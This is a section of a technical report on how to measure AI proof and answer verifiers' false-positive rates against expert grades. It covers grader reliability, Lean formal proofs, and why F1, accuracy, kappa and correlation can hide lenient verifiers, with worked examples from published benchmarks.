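Some solutions will be borderline under any rule. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on First Proof, a test with ten research problems. Its organisers paid experts to spend two days grading the answers. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, which is roughly what a journal means by "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were so close to this line that the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. A pilot round can still expose ambiguities that better wording would remove. For the corpus, four experienced judges first graded about 300 proofs, around 35% of them twice, and the team then refined the instructions.

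Graders should not know which model wrote a solution. The IMProofBench website replaces model names with letters, shuffles the letters separately for each grader, and reveals the names only after the grader has graded all the answers to a question. Graders should not see the verifier's verdict either, because if it influences their grades, the test partly compares the verifier with itself.

A second expert then grades a random sample of the solutions without seeing the first grade. In a pilot for DeepFact, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the grades more accurate. When two grades differ, a third person should read both sets of reasons and decide. The corpus had a coordinator who reviewed disagreements and spoke to any judge with an unusual number of them. Most of these disagreements arose because one judge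 had missed an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

Graders also need the option of answering "uncertain". Suppose experts are uncertain about 30 of 1,000 solutions and sure that 480 are flawed. The verifier accepted 20 of the 30 uncertain solutions and 85 of the 480 flawed ones. If the 20 accepted solutions are sound and the 10 rejected ones are flawed, the false-positive rate is 85/490, or 17.3%. If the 20 are flawed and the 10 are sound, it is 105/500, or 21%. Reporting this range is better than dropping the 30 solutions.

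### What the Open Proof Corpus found

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level, and the rest are from undergraduate competitions. The judges passed 43% of the proofs and marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the solver could not solve the problem, so the judges rarely had that help in identifying incorrect solutions.

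About 10% of the proofs received two grades, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of these, give or take 2.6 points. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 5\%.$$

This assumes that judges fail sound proofs as often as they pass flawed ones, which seems unlikely given how many disagreements came from overlooked errors. At the other extreme, judges never fail a sound proof, but each passes a share $m$ of the flawed ones. Judges failed 57% of proofs, so two judges would disagree on a share $2 \times 0.57 \times m$ of all proofs. A disagreement rate of 9.6% then implies that $m$ is about 8% and that about 12% of the proofs marked correct are flawed. Both estimates are too low if judges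 tend to overlook the same errors, because two judges who miss the same flaw count as agreeing.

After several hundred proofs, the team began to show judges a summary of each proof by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The summary listed up to four possible problems but gave no verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the team compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change and found no significant difference. They still left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini selected among solutions.

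The check is reassuring but not very strong. The mix of problems and solvers changed during the project, which could have hidden a change in agreement. If the summaries helped judges find errors that o4-mini had spotted, agreement with o4-mini should have risen a little, and the check may have been too weak to detect that. Anyone who gives graders summaries like these should produce them with a different model from the verifier under test, and have some solutions graded without them.

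The researchers also tested models as judges on 292 proofs, 36% of which the humans had passed. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human grade on 89.3% of them in a single attempt and on 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on other proofs from the corpus reached 88.1% by majority vote. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human grade on only 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by failing every proof.

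The comparison with humans is rough because the human figure comes from all the proofs with two grades, not from these 292, and the margin of error on GPT-5's scores is over 3 points. On 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's single-attempt agreement fell to 83.6%. Overall agreement doesn't show how many of a judge's errors were false positives.

Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Giving judges the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was significant.

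### Agreement on research-level proofs

Schmitt and colleagues measured how often their graders agreed on 43 questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. On a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and differed by at most one point in 89.6%.

The second figure can mislead anyone using the grades to test a verifier, because a 2 and a 3 are within one point of each other but are opposite verdicts if only a 3 counts as sound. The study does not report how often graders agreed on whether a solution was complete, but the rate must be at least 56.2%, because graders who give the same score also agree on completeness.

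Graders also marked specific errors and achievements. They agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. The experts were least consistent about the reasoning, which is what a proof verifier has to judge. The study probably understates the reliability of the official grades, because the second graders usually knew less about a problem than its author did.

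### Testing experts on hidden items with known answers

Comparing two graders can't reveal an error that both of them missed. Huang and colleagues therefore tested their experts on claims with known correct labels. They took sentences from AI-written research reports and inserted realistic errors, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. They also chose some narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. These test claims made up a quarter of what each expert checked, and the experts did not know which claims were tests.

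The experts were PhD students checking reports on questions they had proposed in their own specialties, and their full pay depended on passing the hidden test. They labelled 60.8% of the test items correctly. The final test set has 143 items, 120 of them with inserted errors, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Even if the experts got all 23 supported claims wrong, they must also have misjudged at least 33 of the 120 altered ones. When they later saw how the researchers had made the items, they confirmed 99.3% of the answers, so faulty test items do not explain the low score.

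The experts then reviewed the same claims in three more rounds, each time seeing the verdict and evidence of a stronger AI agent. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the agent's evidence led them to correct 32 wrong labels and change only 4 right ones to wrong.

This is a reason to show experts a model's evidence, but doing so conflicts with the need to hide the verifier's verdict. One compromise is to record the expert's blind grade first, then show them evidence from a model unrelated to the verifier and record whether they change the grade.

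The 60.8% is not an estimate for people who grade proofs, because a proof is mostly self-contained, while checking a single claim in a research report can take hours of searching the literature. But the same test works for proofs. One can add solutions with known flaws to the graders' queue and count how many they pass. If the flaws were inserted deliberately, the count gives only a rough idea of how many natural errors the graders miss.

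### How expert errors change the measured rate

Suppose a solver writes 500 sound and 500 flawed solutions, and a perfect verifier accepts exactly the sound ones. The experts catch every flaw but wrongly fail 25 (5%) of the sound solutions, so they mark 525 solutions as flawed. The verifier accepted 25 of these. The verifier's measured false-positive rate is therefore 25/525, or 4.8%, although its true rate is zero.

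With $b$ for the base rate and $e$ for the share of sound solutions that experts fail, a perfect verifier's measured false-positive rate is

$$\frac{b\,e}{b\,e + (1-b)}.$$

The distortion grows as the solver improves. If 90% of solutions are sound, the experts wrongly fail 45 and correctly fail 100. The perfect verifier passes those 45, so it appears to have a false-positive rate of 31% (45 of 145). If only 10% are sound, the apparent rate is 0.6%.

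These experts' errors make it hard to show that a verifier's false positive rate is below 1%. If half of all solutions are sound, a set of 300 that the experts marked as unsound would include about 14 sound ones. A perfect verifier would accept all 14, so its measured false positive rate would be about 5%.

Another expert should therefore regrade every solution that the verifier accepted and the first expert failed, which is only 25 solutions in the first example. Regrading only these can lower the measured rate but not raise it, because it can remove false positives but not find new ones. The other expert should therefore also regrade some of the solutions that both the verifier and the first expert accepted.

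### When the expert and the verifier miss the same flaw

When experts miss a flaw, the effect on the measured false-positive rate depends on whether the verifier missed it too. The verifier in the running example accepts 475 of 500 sound solutions and 100 of 500 flawed ones, so its true false-positive rate is 20%. Only the experts' grades change in the table.

| Experts' errors | Agreement with verifier | Measured false-positive rate |
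|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 20% |
| Fail 25 sound solutions, at random | 85.3% | 23.6% |
| Pass 50 flawed solutions, at random | 84.5% | 20% |
| Pass 50 flawed solutions that the verifier also accepts | 92.5% | 11.1% |

If experts miss flaws at random, they miss the same share in solutions the verifier accepts as in solutions it rejects, so the measured false positive rate stays at 20%. In the last row, the experts mark half of the verifier's 100 false positives as correct. Agreement rises by five points and the measured rate falls by almost half, even though the verifier still accepts the same 100 flawed solutions.

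The DeepFact experiment shows that errors of this kind are hard to remove. In the first auditing round, the expert and the AI agent had both been wrong on 16 of the 143 test items, and the audit corrected none of them. Later rounds corrected a few, but by then the experts were reviewing stronger agents.

People and models probably miss the same flaws in proofs fairly often. *Critical or Compliant?* found that both are bad at noticing missing premises. Schmitt and colleagues observed that a model's solution often depends on one wrong assumption, stated confidently and sometimes presented as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, which can look like independent confirmation.

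Training a verifier on expert grades, as with the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the Open Proof Corpus, can make the problem worse because it rewards the verifier for passing flawed proofs that the graders passed. If the same graders also grade the test proofs, these false positives may not show up in the results.

### What a formal proof can replace

If the solver writes its solution in Lean, a computer checks the proof, so the check does not depend on a reader's attention. Experts only have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, which they can do once per problem instead of once per solution.

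The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much reading this can save. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read it all, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but the Lean community confirmed it within a day. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof, and that two comparison tools confirmed its statement was identical to the one already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. That statement came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had to trust Claude to state the problem correctly.

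*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong formal statements that the AI writing the proofs missed in several rounds of checking. A human found them by constructing counterexamples, and the paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

It is also worth confirming that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, checked this one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without this check. The bug affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean.

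A formal proof is much less useful for labelling a solution written in ordinary prose, because someone has to translate the solution first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it fixed the mistake and returned a valid proof. If that result were used as the label, the flawed solution would be counted as sound, and a verifier's correct rejection of it would be counted as a false negative.

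The same can happen in serious work. In OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, one bound in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version of that bound needs five. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, though they do not claim the proof is wrong.

Lean can still provide evidence about individual steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a grading system that splits a written proof into small steps and counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original step. A disproof of a faithfully translated step is good evidence that the solution is flawed. But a translation can drop an assumption or reverse an implication and still compile, so an expert should check a sample of translations against the original steps.

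## Why F1, accuracy and correlation can hide false positives

Most papers sum up a verifier in one number, usually its accuracy, its F1 or the correlation between its scores and the experts'. Each number reflects the false-positive rate together with other factors, such as the false-negative rate and the share of correct solutions in the test set. A verifier can therefore score well while accepting many flawed solutions, and two verifiers with the same score can have very different false-positive rates.

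### The formulas and what they leave out

Write TP for the number of sound solutions the verifier accepts, FN for the sound ones it rejects, FP for the flawed ones it accepts, TN for the flawed ones it rejects, and N for the total. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Accuracy counts accepting a flawed solution and rejecting a sound one as equal errors, so it mostly reflects performance on the larger class. F1 leaves out true negatives, which here are flawed solutions the verifier correctly rejects, so adding 1,000 blatantly wrong solutions to a test set does not change the verifier's F1 if it rejects them all.

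The next two measures use the share of sound solutions accepted, $TPR = TP/(TP+FN)$, and the share of flawed solutions rejected, $TNR = TN/(TN+FP)$. The false-positive rate is $1-TNR$.

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{TPR+TNR}{2}, \qquad J = TPR+TNR-1$$

$J$ is Youden's index. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank verifiers in the same order. A verifier that gives every solution the same verdict scores 0 on Youden's index and 0.5 on balanced accuracy. Neither measure depends on the base rate.

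The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between verdicts and expert grades, with both coded as 0 or 1:

$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$, which is the same as accuracy, with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated graders would reach if each kept its own overall acceptance rate:

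$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)+(TN+FN)(TN+FP)}{N^2}$$

Swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives doesn't change accuracy, F1, Matthews correlation or kappa, so none of these metrics shows which kind of error is more common. Matthews correlation and kappa use all four confusion-matrix counts, but both also change with the base rate.

### One verifier at three base rates

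The verifier in the running example accepts 95% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones. Here are its scores on three test sets that differ only in the share of sound solutions.

| Measure | 80% sound | 50% sound | 10% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| F1 with flawed solutions as the positive class | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
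| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Youden's index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The false-positive rate is 20% in every column. Someone who sees only an F1 of 0.95 on easy problems can't tell that about two thirds of the solutions the verifier accepts on hard problems will be flawed.

A verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, the fraction of solutions that are sound. When 80% of solutions are sound, its F1 is 0.89, slightly higher than that of the verifier in the running example when 50% are sound. An F1 score therefore means little without the F1 of accepting everything on the same test set.

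A strict verifier can also get a lower F1 than a lenient one. Suppose a second verifier has the error rates of the running example swapped, so that it accepts 80% of sound solutions and 5% of flawed ones. When 80% of solutions are sound, its F1 is 0.883, just below the 0.889 for accepting everything, although 98.5% of the solutions it accepts are sound. When half are sound, it has the same accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden's index, Matthews correlation and kappa as the verifier in the running example. But F1 is higher for the running example (0.88 against 0.86), even though that verifier accepts four times as many flawed solutions.

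Two verifiers can have the same F1 score on the same test set but very different false-positive rates. With 800 sound and 200 flawed solutions, the verifier in the running example accepts 40 of the flawed ones, a false-positive rate of 20%, and has an F1 of 0.95. A verifier that accepts all 800 sound solutions and 84 of the flawed ones also has an F1 of 0.95, but its false-positive rate is 42%.

### Accuracy when flaws are rare

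In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 1,152 steps from solutions to competition problems. Only 129 steps (11.2%) contained an error. The model either gave its verdict directly or wrote out its reasons first. Errors are the positive class for F1 here.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Flawed steps accepted |
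|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 84% | 0.35 | about 61% |
| Reasons, then verdict | 77% | 0.40 | about 33% |
| Always answers "no error" | 89% | 0 | 100% |

The last column follows from the other two. A judge that gave $E$ wrong verdicts caught $F_1E/(2(1-F_1))$ errors. The verdict-only judge gave about 187 wrong verdicts, so it caught about 51 of the 129 errors.

The more accurate these judges were, the higher their false-positive rates. Having the judge write out its reasons roughly halved the false-positive rate, but it also raised the share of good steps that the judge rejected from about 11% to about 21%. Good steps outnumbered flawed ones by eight to one, so accuracy fell.

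### Swapping the positive class

As the problems in the table get harder, the running verifier's F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.51 if sound solutions are the positive class, but rises from 0.80 to 0.89 if flawed ones are. The choice of positive class therefore determines whether the verifier seems to do better on easy or hard problems.

Even when flawed solutions are the positive class, F1 gives a missed flaw and a false alarm the same weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, compares two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69.

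Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), even though it missed nearly twice as many violations. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is also higher. Judge B might still be the right choice if false alarms do enough harm, but someone who saw only these scores would not know that choosing it means accepting more missed violations in exchange for fewer false alarms.

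### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa falls when one class is rare, because two graders who both pass nearly everything agree most of the time by chance. Dücker and colleagues report that two experts agreed on 92.1% of their marking-scheme items, with a kappa of 0.82. Chance agreement was about 56%, since about a third of the items were unmet. If both experts had marked 95% of items as met and still agreed on 92.1%, kappa would have been about 0.17.

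So a low kappa can result from a high false-positive rate or from having few flawed solutions in the set. If 950 of 1,000 solutions are sound, and a verifier accepts 930 of them along with 30 of the 50 flawed ones, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.42. The low kappa is a useful warning here, because the false-positive rate is 60%. On a set with 980 sound solutions and 20 flawed ones, the running verifier also agrees with the experts about 95% of the time. Its kappa is even lower, at 0.36, although its false-positive rate is only 20%.

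Collot and colleagues also object to kappa on principle. They argue that it measures how consistently two people apply the same labels, and that correcting for chance makes no sense when one set of labels is the truth. This objection is fair if the expert grades are nearly free of errors. If the grades are less reliable, the verifier is partly being compared with another fallible grader, so kappa measures something relevant, but it still doesn't show how many flawed solutions the verifier accepted.

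### What balanced accuracy is good for

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare models. If a share $x$ of a solver's output is sound, the verifier will accept a share

$$y = TPR\cdot x + FPR\cdot(1-x) = FPR + J\,x.$$

If two solvers' shares of sound solutions differ by $\Delta x$, their shares of accepted solutions differ by $J\,\Delta x$. The verifier in the running example has a $J$ of 0.75. It accepts 65% of the output of a solver that is right 60% of the time and 50% of the output of one that is right 40% of the time, so it shrinks a 20-point gap to 15 points. When a verifier's verdicts are used as rewards in training, $J$ is also the average difference in reward between sound and flawed solutions.

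In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking the models 75.2% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation kept each judge's error rates the same across models, which favours balanced accuracy. A real judge may be more lenient towards related models, and Collot and colleagues say that no choice of metric would fix this.

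Balanced accuracy is a worse guide for filtering training data. In another of their examples, two judges label 1,000 items, 200 of which are positive. Suppose the positives are sound solutions. Judge A accepts 50 sound solutions and 20 flawed ones, and B accepts 40 sound ones and no flawed ones. Balanced accuracy slightly favours A (0.61 against 0.60), but most people building a training set would give up ten sound solutions to avoid 20 flawed ones.

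In a larger example, *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verification programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on valid and invalid solutions. On their main score, Youden's index as a percentage, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol nearly tied at 53.4 and 52.9. But Kimi K3's programs failed to reject 16.8% of invalid solutions, while GPT-5.6-sol's failed to reject only 4.0%. (These figures include a few cases where a program crashed or gave no verdict.) If only 10% of solutions were valid and every solution not rejected entered a training set, about 32% of the set would be valid with Kimi K3's programs and about 61% with GPT-5.6-sol's.

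The false-positive rate can also mislead on its own. On tasks where they had to check the state of an environment, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but only 23.0% of the valid ones.

### ProcessBench's "F1" is a different measure

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, published 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts had marked the earliest error, if there was one. A verifier has to name that step or say that there is no error. Its "F1" is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a_f$, and its accuracy on sound ones, $a_s$:

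$$\frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f+a_s}$$

The usual F1 is also a harmonic mean, but of precision and the share of the positive class found. The difference matters most for a verifier that accepts everything, which scores zero on ProcessBench's F1 but can score as high as 0.89 on the usual F1 in the example above. The verifier in the running example would score 0.87 on ProcessBench's F1 at every base rate, assuming it names the right step whenever it rejects a flawed solution.

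The shared name has already caused confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a later benchmark, calls the ProcessBench score "negative F1", which is the usual F1 with flawed solutions as the positive class. For the verifier in the running example, negative F1 would vary from 0.80 to 0.89 across the three base rates. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as ProcessBench but calls it Balanced F1 to avoid this confusion.

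Balanced F1 doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure what share of accepted solutions is sound. For the running verifier, that share falls from 95% to 35% across the three test sets while Balanced F1 stays at 0.87. The strict verifier also scores 0.87, although its false-positive rate is a quarter of the running verifier's.

Verifiers with the same score can behave very differently. On ProcessBench's problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both scored 46.7. Llama-3.1-70B found the error in 35.1% of flawed solutions and passed 69.9% of sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B found the error in 31.0% of flawed solutions but passed 94.1% of sound ones.

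These figures also don't give the models' false-positive rates. If a verifier rejects a flawed solution but marks the wrong step as the error, ProcessBench counts that as a failure, even though a filter would be right to discard the solution. The false-positive rates could therefore be anything up to 64.9% for the older model and 69.0% for the newer one.

Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy next to Balanced F1, and from the two together one can recover both underlying rates. If $m$ is the balanced accuracy and $h$ the Balanced F1, the rates are

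$$m \pm \sqrt{m(m-h)}.$$

GPT-4.1, judging single steps of Olympiad-level proofs, had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a Balanced F1 of 24.7%. Together, these scores imply that it judged one class of steps, correct or flawed, accurately about 98% of the time and the other about 14% of the time. The scores don't show which class is which, but the paper's plots show that weak verifiers accept nearly every step. So GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the flawed ones. A coin flip would score 50% on both measures, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly better than chance on balanced accuracy but much worse on Balanced F1.

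### Similar F1, opposite errors

Dücker and colleagues show the same problem with the usual F1, using real verifiers and expert grades. Their first test set has 2,464 marking-scheme items from 24 investment-banking tasks, and their second has 396 items from personal-productivity tasks. They treat "unmet" as the positive class, so what they call a false negative is a false positive in this report. The rates below are calculated from their average error counts.

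| Verifier | Test set | F1 | Unmet items accepted | Met items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash | Banking | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gandalf with GPT-6.1-Sol | Banking | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Archipelago with Gemini 3 Flash | Productivity | 0.842 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge with Gemini 3 Flash | Productivity | 0.827 | 21% | 19% |

Gandalf, the team's own verifier, is an agent that opens the files it is judging. Changing its model from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol made no statistically clear difference to F1, but it cut the false-positive rate to a fifth and more than doubled the false-negative rate. With met items as the positive class, F1 would be 0.93 for the Gemini version and 0.90 for the GPT version, which would increase the Gemini version's lead even though it has far more false positives.

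On the productivity tasks, the F1 scores of Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge differ by only 0.015. Yet Archipelago rejected half of the items that the agents had met, while Agent-as-a-Judge accepted about eight times as many unmet items as Archipelago did. If they were used as rewards in training, Archipelago would often withhold credit for good work, and Agent-as-a-Judge would more often reward bad work.

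F1 scores from the two test sets are not comparable either. A verifier that marks everything as unmet scores 0.504 on the banking items, where about a third are unmet, and 0.747 on the productivity items, where about 60% are. Dücker and colleagues suggest reporting both kinds of error alongside F1, but they did not measure how either kind affects a model in training.

### Correlation between average scores

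*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad-level tests from Google DeepMind. Its proof grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each proof using a reference solution and grading guidelines. It graded 840 proofs that experts had already scored, which 14 models had written for 60 problems.

The researchers averaged each model's scores and compared the grader's averages with the experts'. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

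Models did much worse at grading single proofs. In another part of IMO-Bench, they sorted 1,000 proofs into four classes (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) without a reference solution or guidelines. The best of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the experts' class for 54.0% of the proofs. Guessing would get about 25%, because the classes are roughly equal in size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the proof grader, got 44.3%. These are all 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the gap between the two kinds of result would arise with any imperfect grader.

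Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is averaging. If a grader's errors on individual proofs are typically 2 points out of 7 and are independent, the typical error in an average over 30 proofs is $2/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.4 points. If the models' true averages typically lie 1 point from their overall mean, the correlation will be about 0.94, even though the grader is often far off on individual proofs. The models in this test differed widely, with expert scores on the advanced problems ranging from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points. Correlation tends to be lower among more similar systems, which may partly explain why it fell to 0.87 for the internal ones.

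Averaging removes random errors but not systematic leniency, and correlation can't detect that leniency. Because $y = FPR + J\,x$ is a straight line, the acceptance rates of the verifier in the running example would correlate almost perfectly with the true shares of sound solutions, given enough problems per solver. The same is true of a verifier that accepts 90% of sound solutions and 80% of flawed ones. With enough data, it would rank solvers correctly but be nearly useless as a filter.

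The second reason is that the proof grader had a reference solution and guidelines for each problem, while the models in the four-class test had neither. A correlation measured with a reference is therefore weak evidence of how a reference-free verifier will perform. But the two tests also used different proofs and measures, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the missing context and how much from averaging.

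The 54.0% doesn't indicate the false-positive rate either. If only fully correct proofs count as sound, calling a worthless proof "partial" is an error in the four-class test but does no harm in a filter, which would reject the proof anyway. Among the 840 proofs, the proof grader confused these two classes most often.

Luong and colleagues found that their proof grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct proofs. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter.

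### The interval around a small rate

IMO-Bench also has an answer checker, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare a solution's final answer with the answer key. Judged only on final answers, the checker accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers (a false-positive rate of 0.4%) and rejected 8 of 525 right ones (a false-negative rate of 1.5%).

A rate based on one event is very uncertain. The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, runs from −0.35% to 1.1% here. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. An exact interval takes as its upper end the value of $p$ at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one false positive or none:

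$$(1-p)^{275} + 275\,p\,(1-p)^{274} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 2.0\%$$

The same method, applied to the chance of seeing one or more, gives a lower end of about 0.01%. So if the checker were given 100,000 wrong answers, it might accept anywhere from about 10 to about 2,000. The true interval is probably a little wider, because the 800 solutions apparently include two for each of 400 problems and so are not fully independent.

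### What to report

A useful report gives at least the false-positive and false-negative rates (each with its counts and interval), the base rate of the test set, and the precision at the base rate expected in use. The table gives these figures for the running verifier and for the IMO-Bench answer checker, assuming that 10% of solutions in use will be sound.

| | Running verifier | Answer checker |
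|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% (17–24%) | 1/275 = 0.4% (0.01–2.0%) |
| False-negative rate | 25/500 = 5% (3–7%) | 8/525 = 1.5% (0.7–3.0%) |
| Base rate of the test set | 50% | 66% |
| Precision if 10% are sound | 35% (30–39%) | 97% (84–99.9%) |

Each precision range runs from the value with both error rates at the favourable ends of their intervals to the value with both at the unfavourable ends. Because the answer checker had only one false positive, the share of its accepted answers that would be wrong could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6.

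With the counts, a reader can calculate every other measure in this section, or the precision for a different solver. If the base rate is uncertain, it helps to give the precision at both ends of its likely range. For the verifier in the running example, precision is 35% if 10% of solutions are sound and 67% if 30% are.

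## What comparisons with expert graders have found

When judged only on final answers, answer checkers rarely accept a wrong one. In measurements published up to September 2026 and collected by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics but accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. When one team audited 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% turned out to be correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of a difference in language, formatting or notation.

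A checker's verdicts depend a good deal on its settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a reproducible false positive. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, one checker accepted answers that were off by one, presumably because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. This barely affects an average over thousands of problems, but off-by-one errors are common on counting problems, which often have large answers.

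Models that compare answers with a key tend to be more lenient than rule-based checkers. On the 500 items where a model judge made the 168 false positives described earlier, a rule-based checker made none. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones in a test where the wrong responses contained artificial errors.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

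Answer checkers do much worse when the standard is sound reasoning, because they accept every flawed solution that ends in the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported in 2022 that, on average, 8% of right-answer solutions from Minerva, Google's mathematics model of the time, had flawed reasoning. The figure rose to 30% for the hardest problems.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues did a broader inspection of solutions from six open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The problems came from school competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a set of Olympiad-level questions. The researchers let each model make many attempts, up to 256 in some experiments, and picked one solution by a reward model's score, a weighted vote or a tree search. Annotators then read the solutions with correct final answers step by step.

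The flawed share again rose with difficulty and was higher for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. On AIME problems, even the smallest specialised model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower flawed share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Making more attempts raised the number of right answers but did not close the gap between the accuracy measured by an answer checker and that found by the annotators.

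These models date from 2024 and did not produce the long chains of reasoning that later models do. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* covers some later models. Its main solver was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained with a reward for right final answers. Four PhD students examined its solutions to 170 competition problems and sorted the flawed solutions that reached the right answer into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. There were 22 cases of reaching the right number by coincidence and 21 of miracle steps.

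In one case, the model had to undo a three-step process six times but undid it only twice, because it counted each step as a whole round. Its answer was still right by coincidence, because applying this particular process twice returns every point to where it started.

The miracle steps seem to have a different cause. The researchers made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 likeliest answers. For problems where it had produced a miracle step, the right answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flaw. The model may have memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though the evidence is only a correlation.

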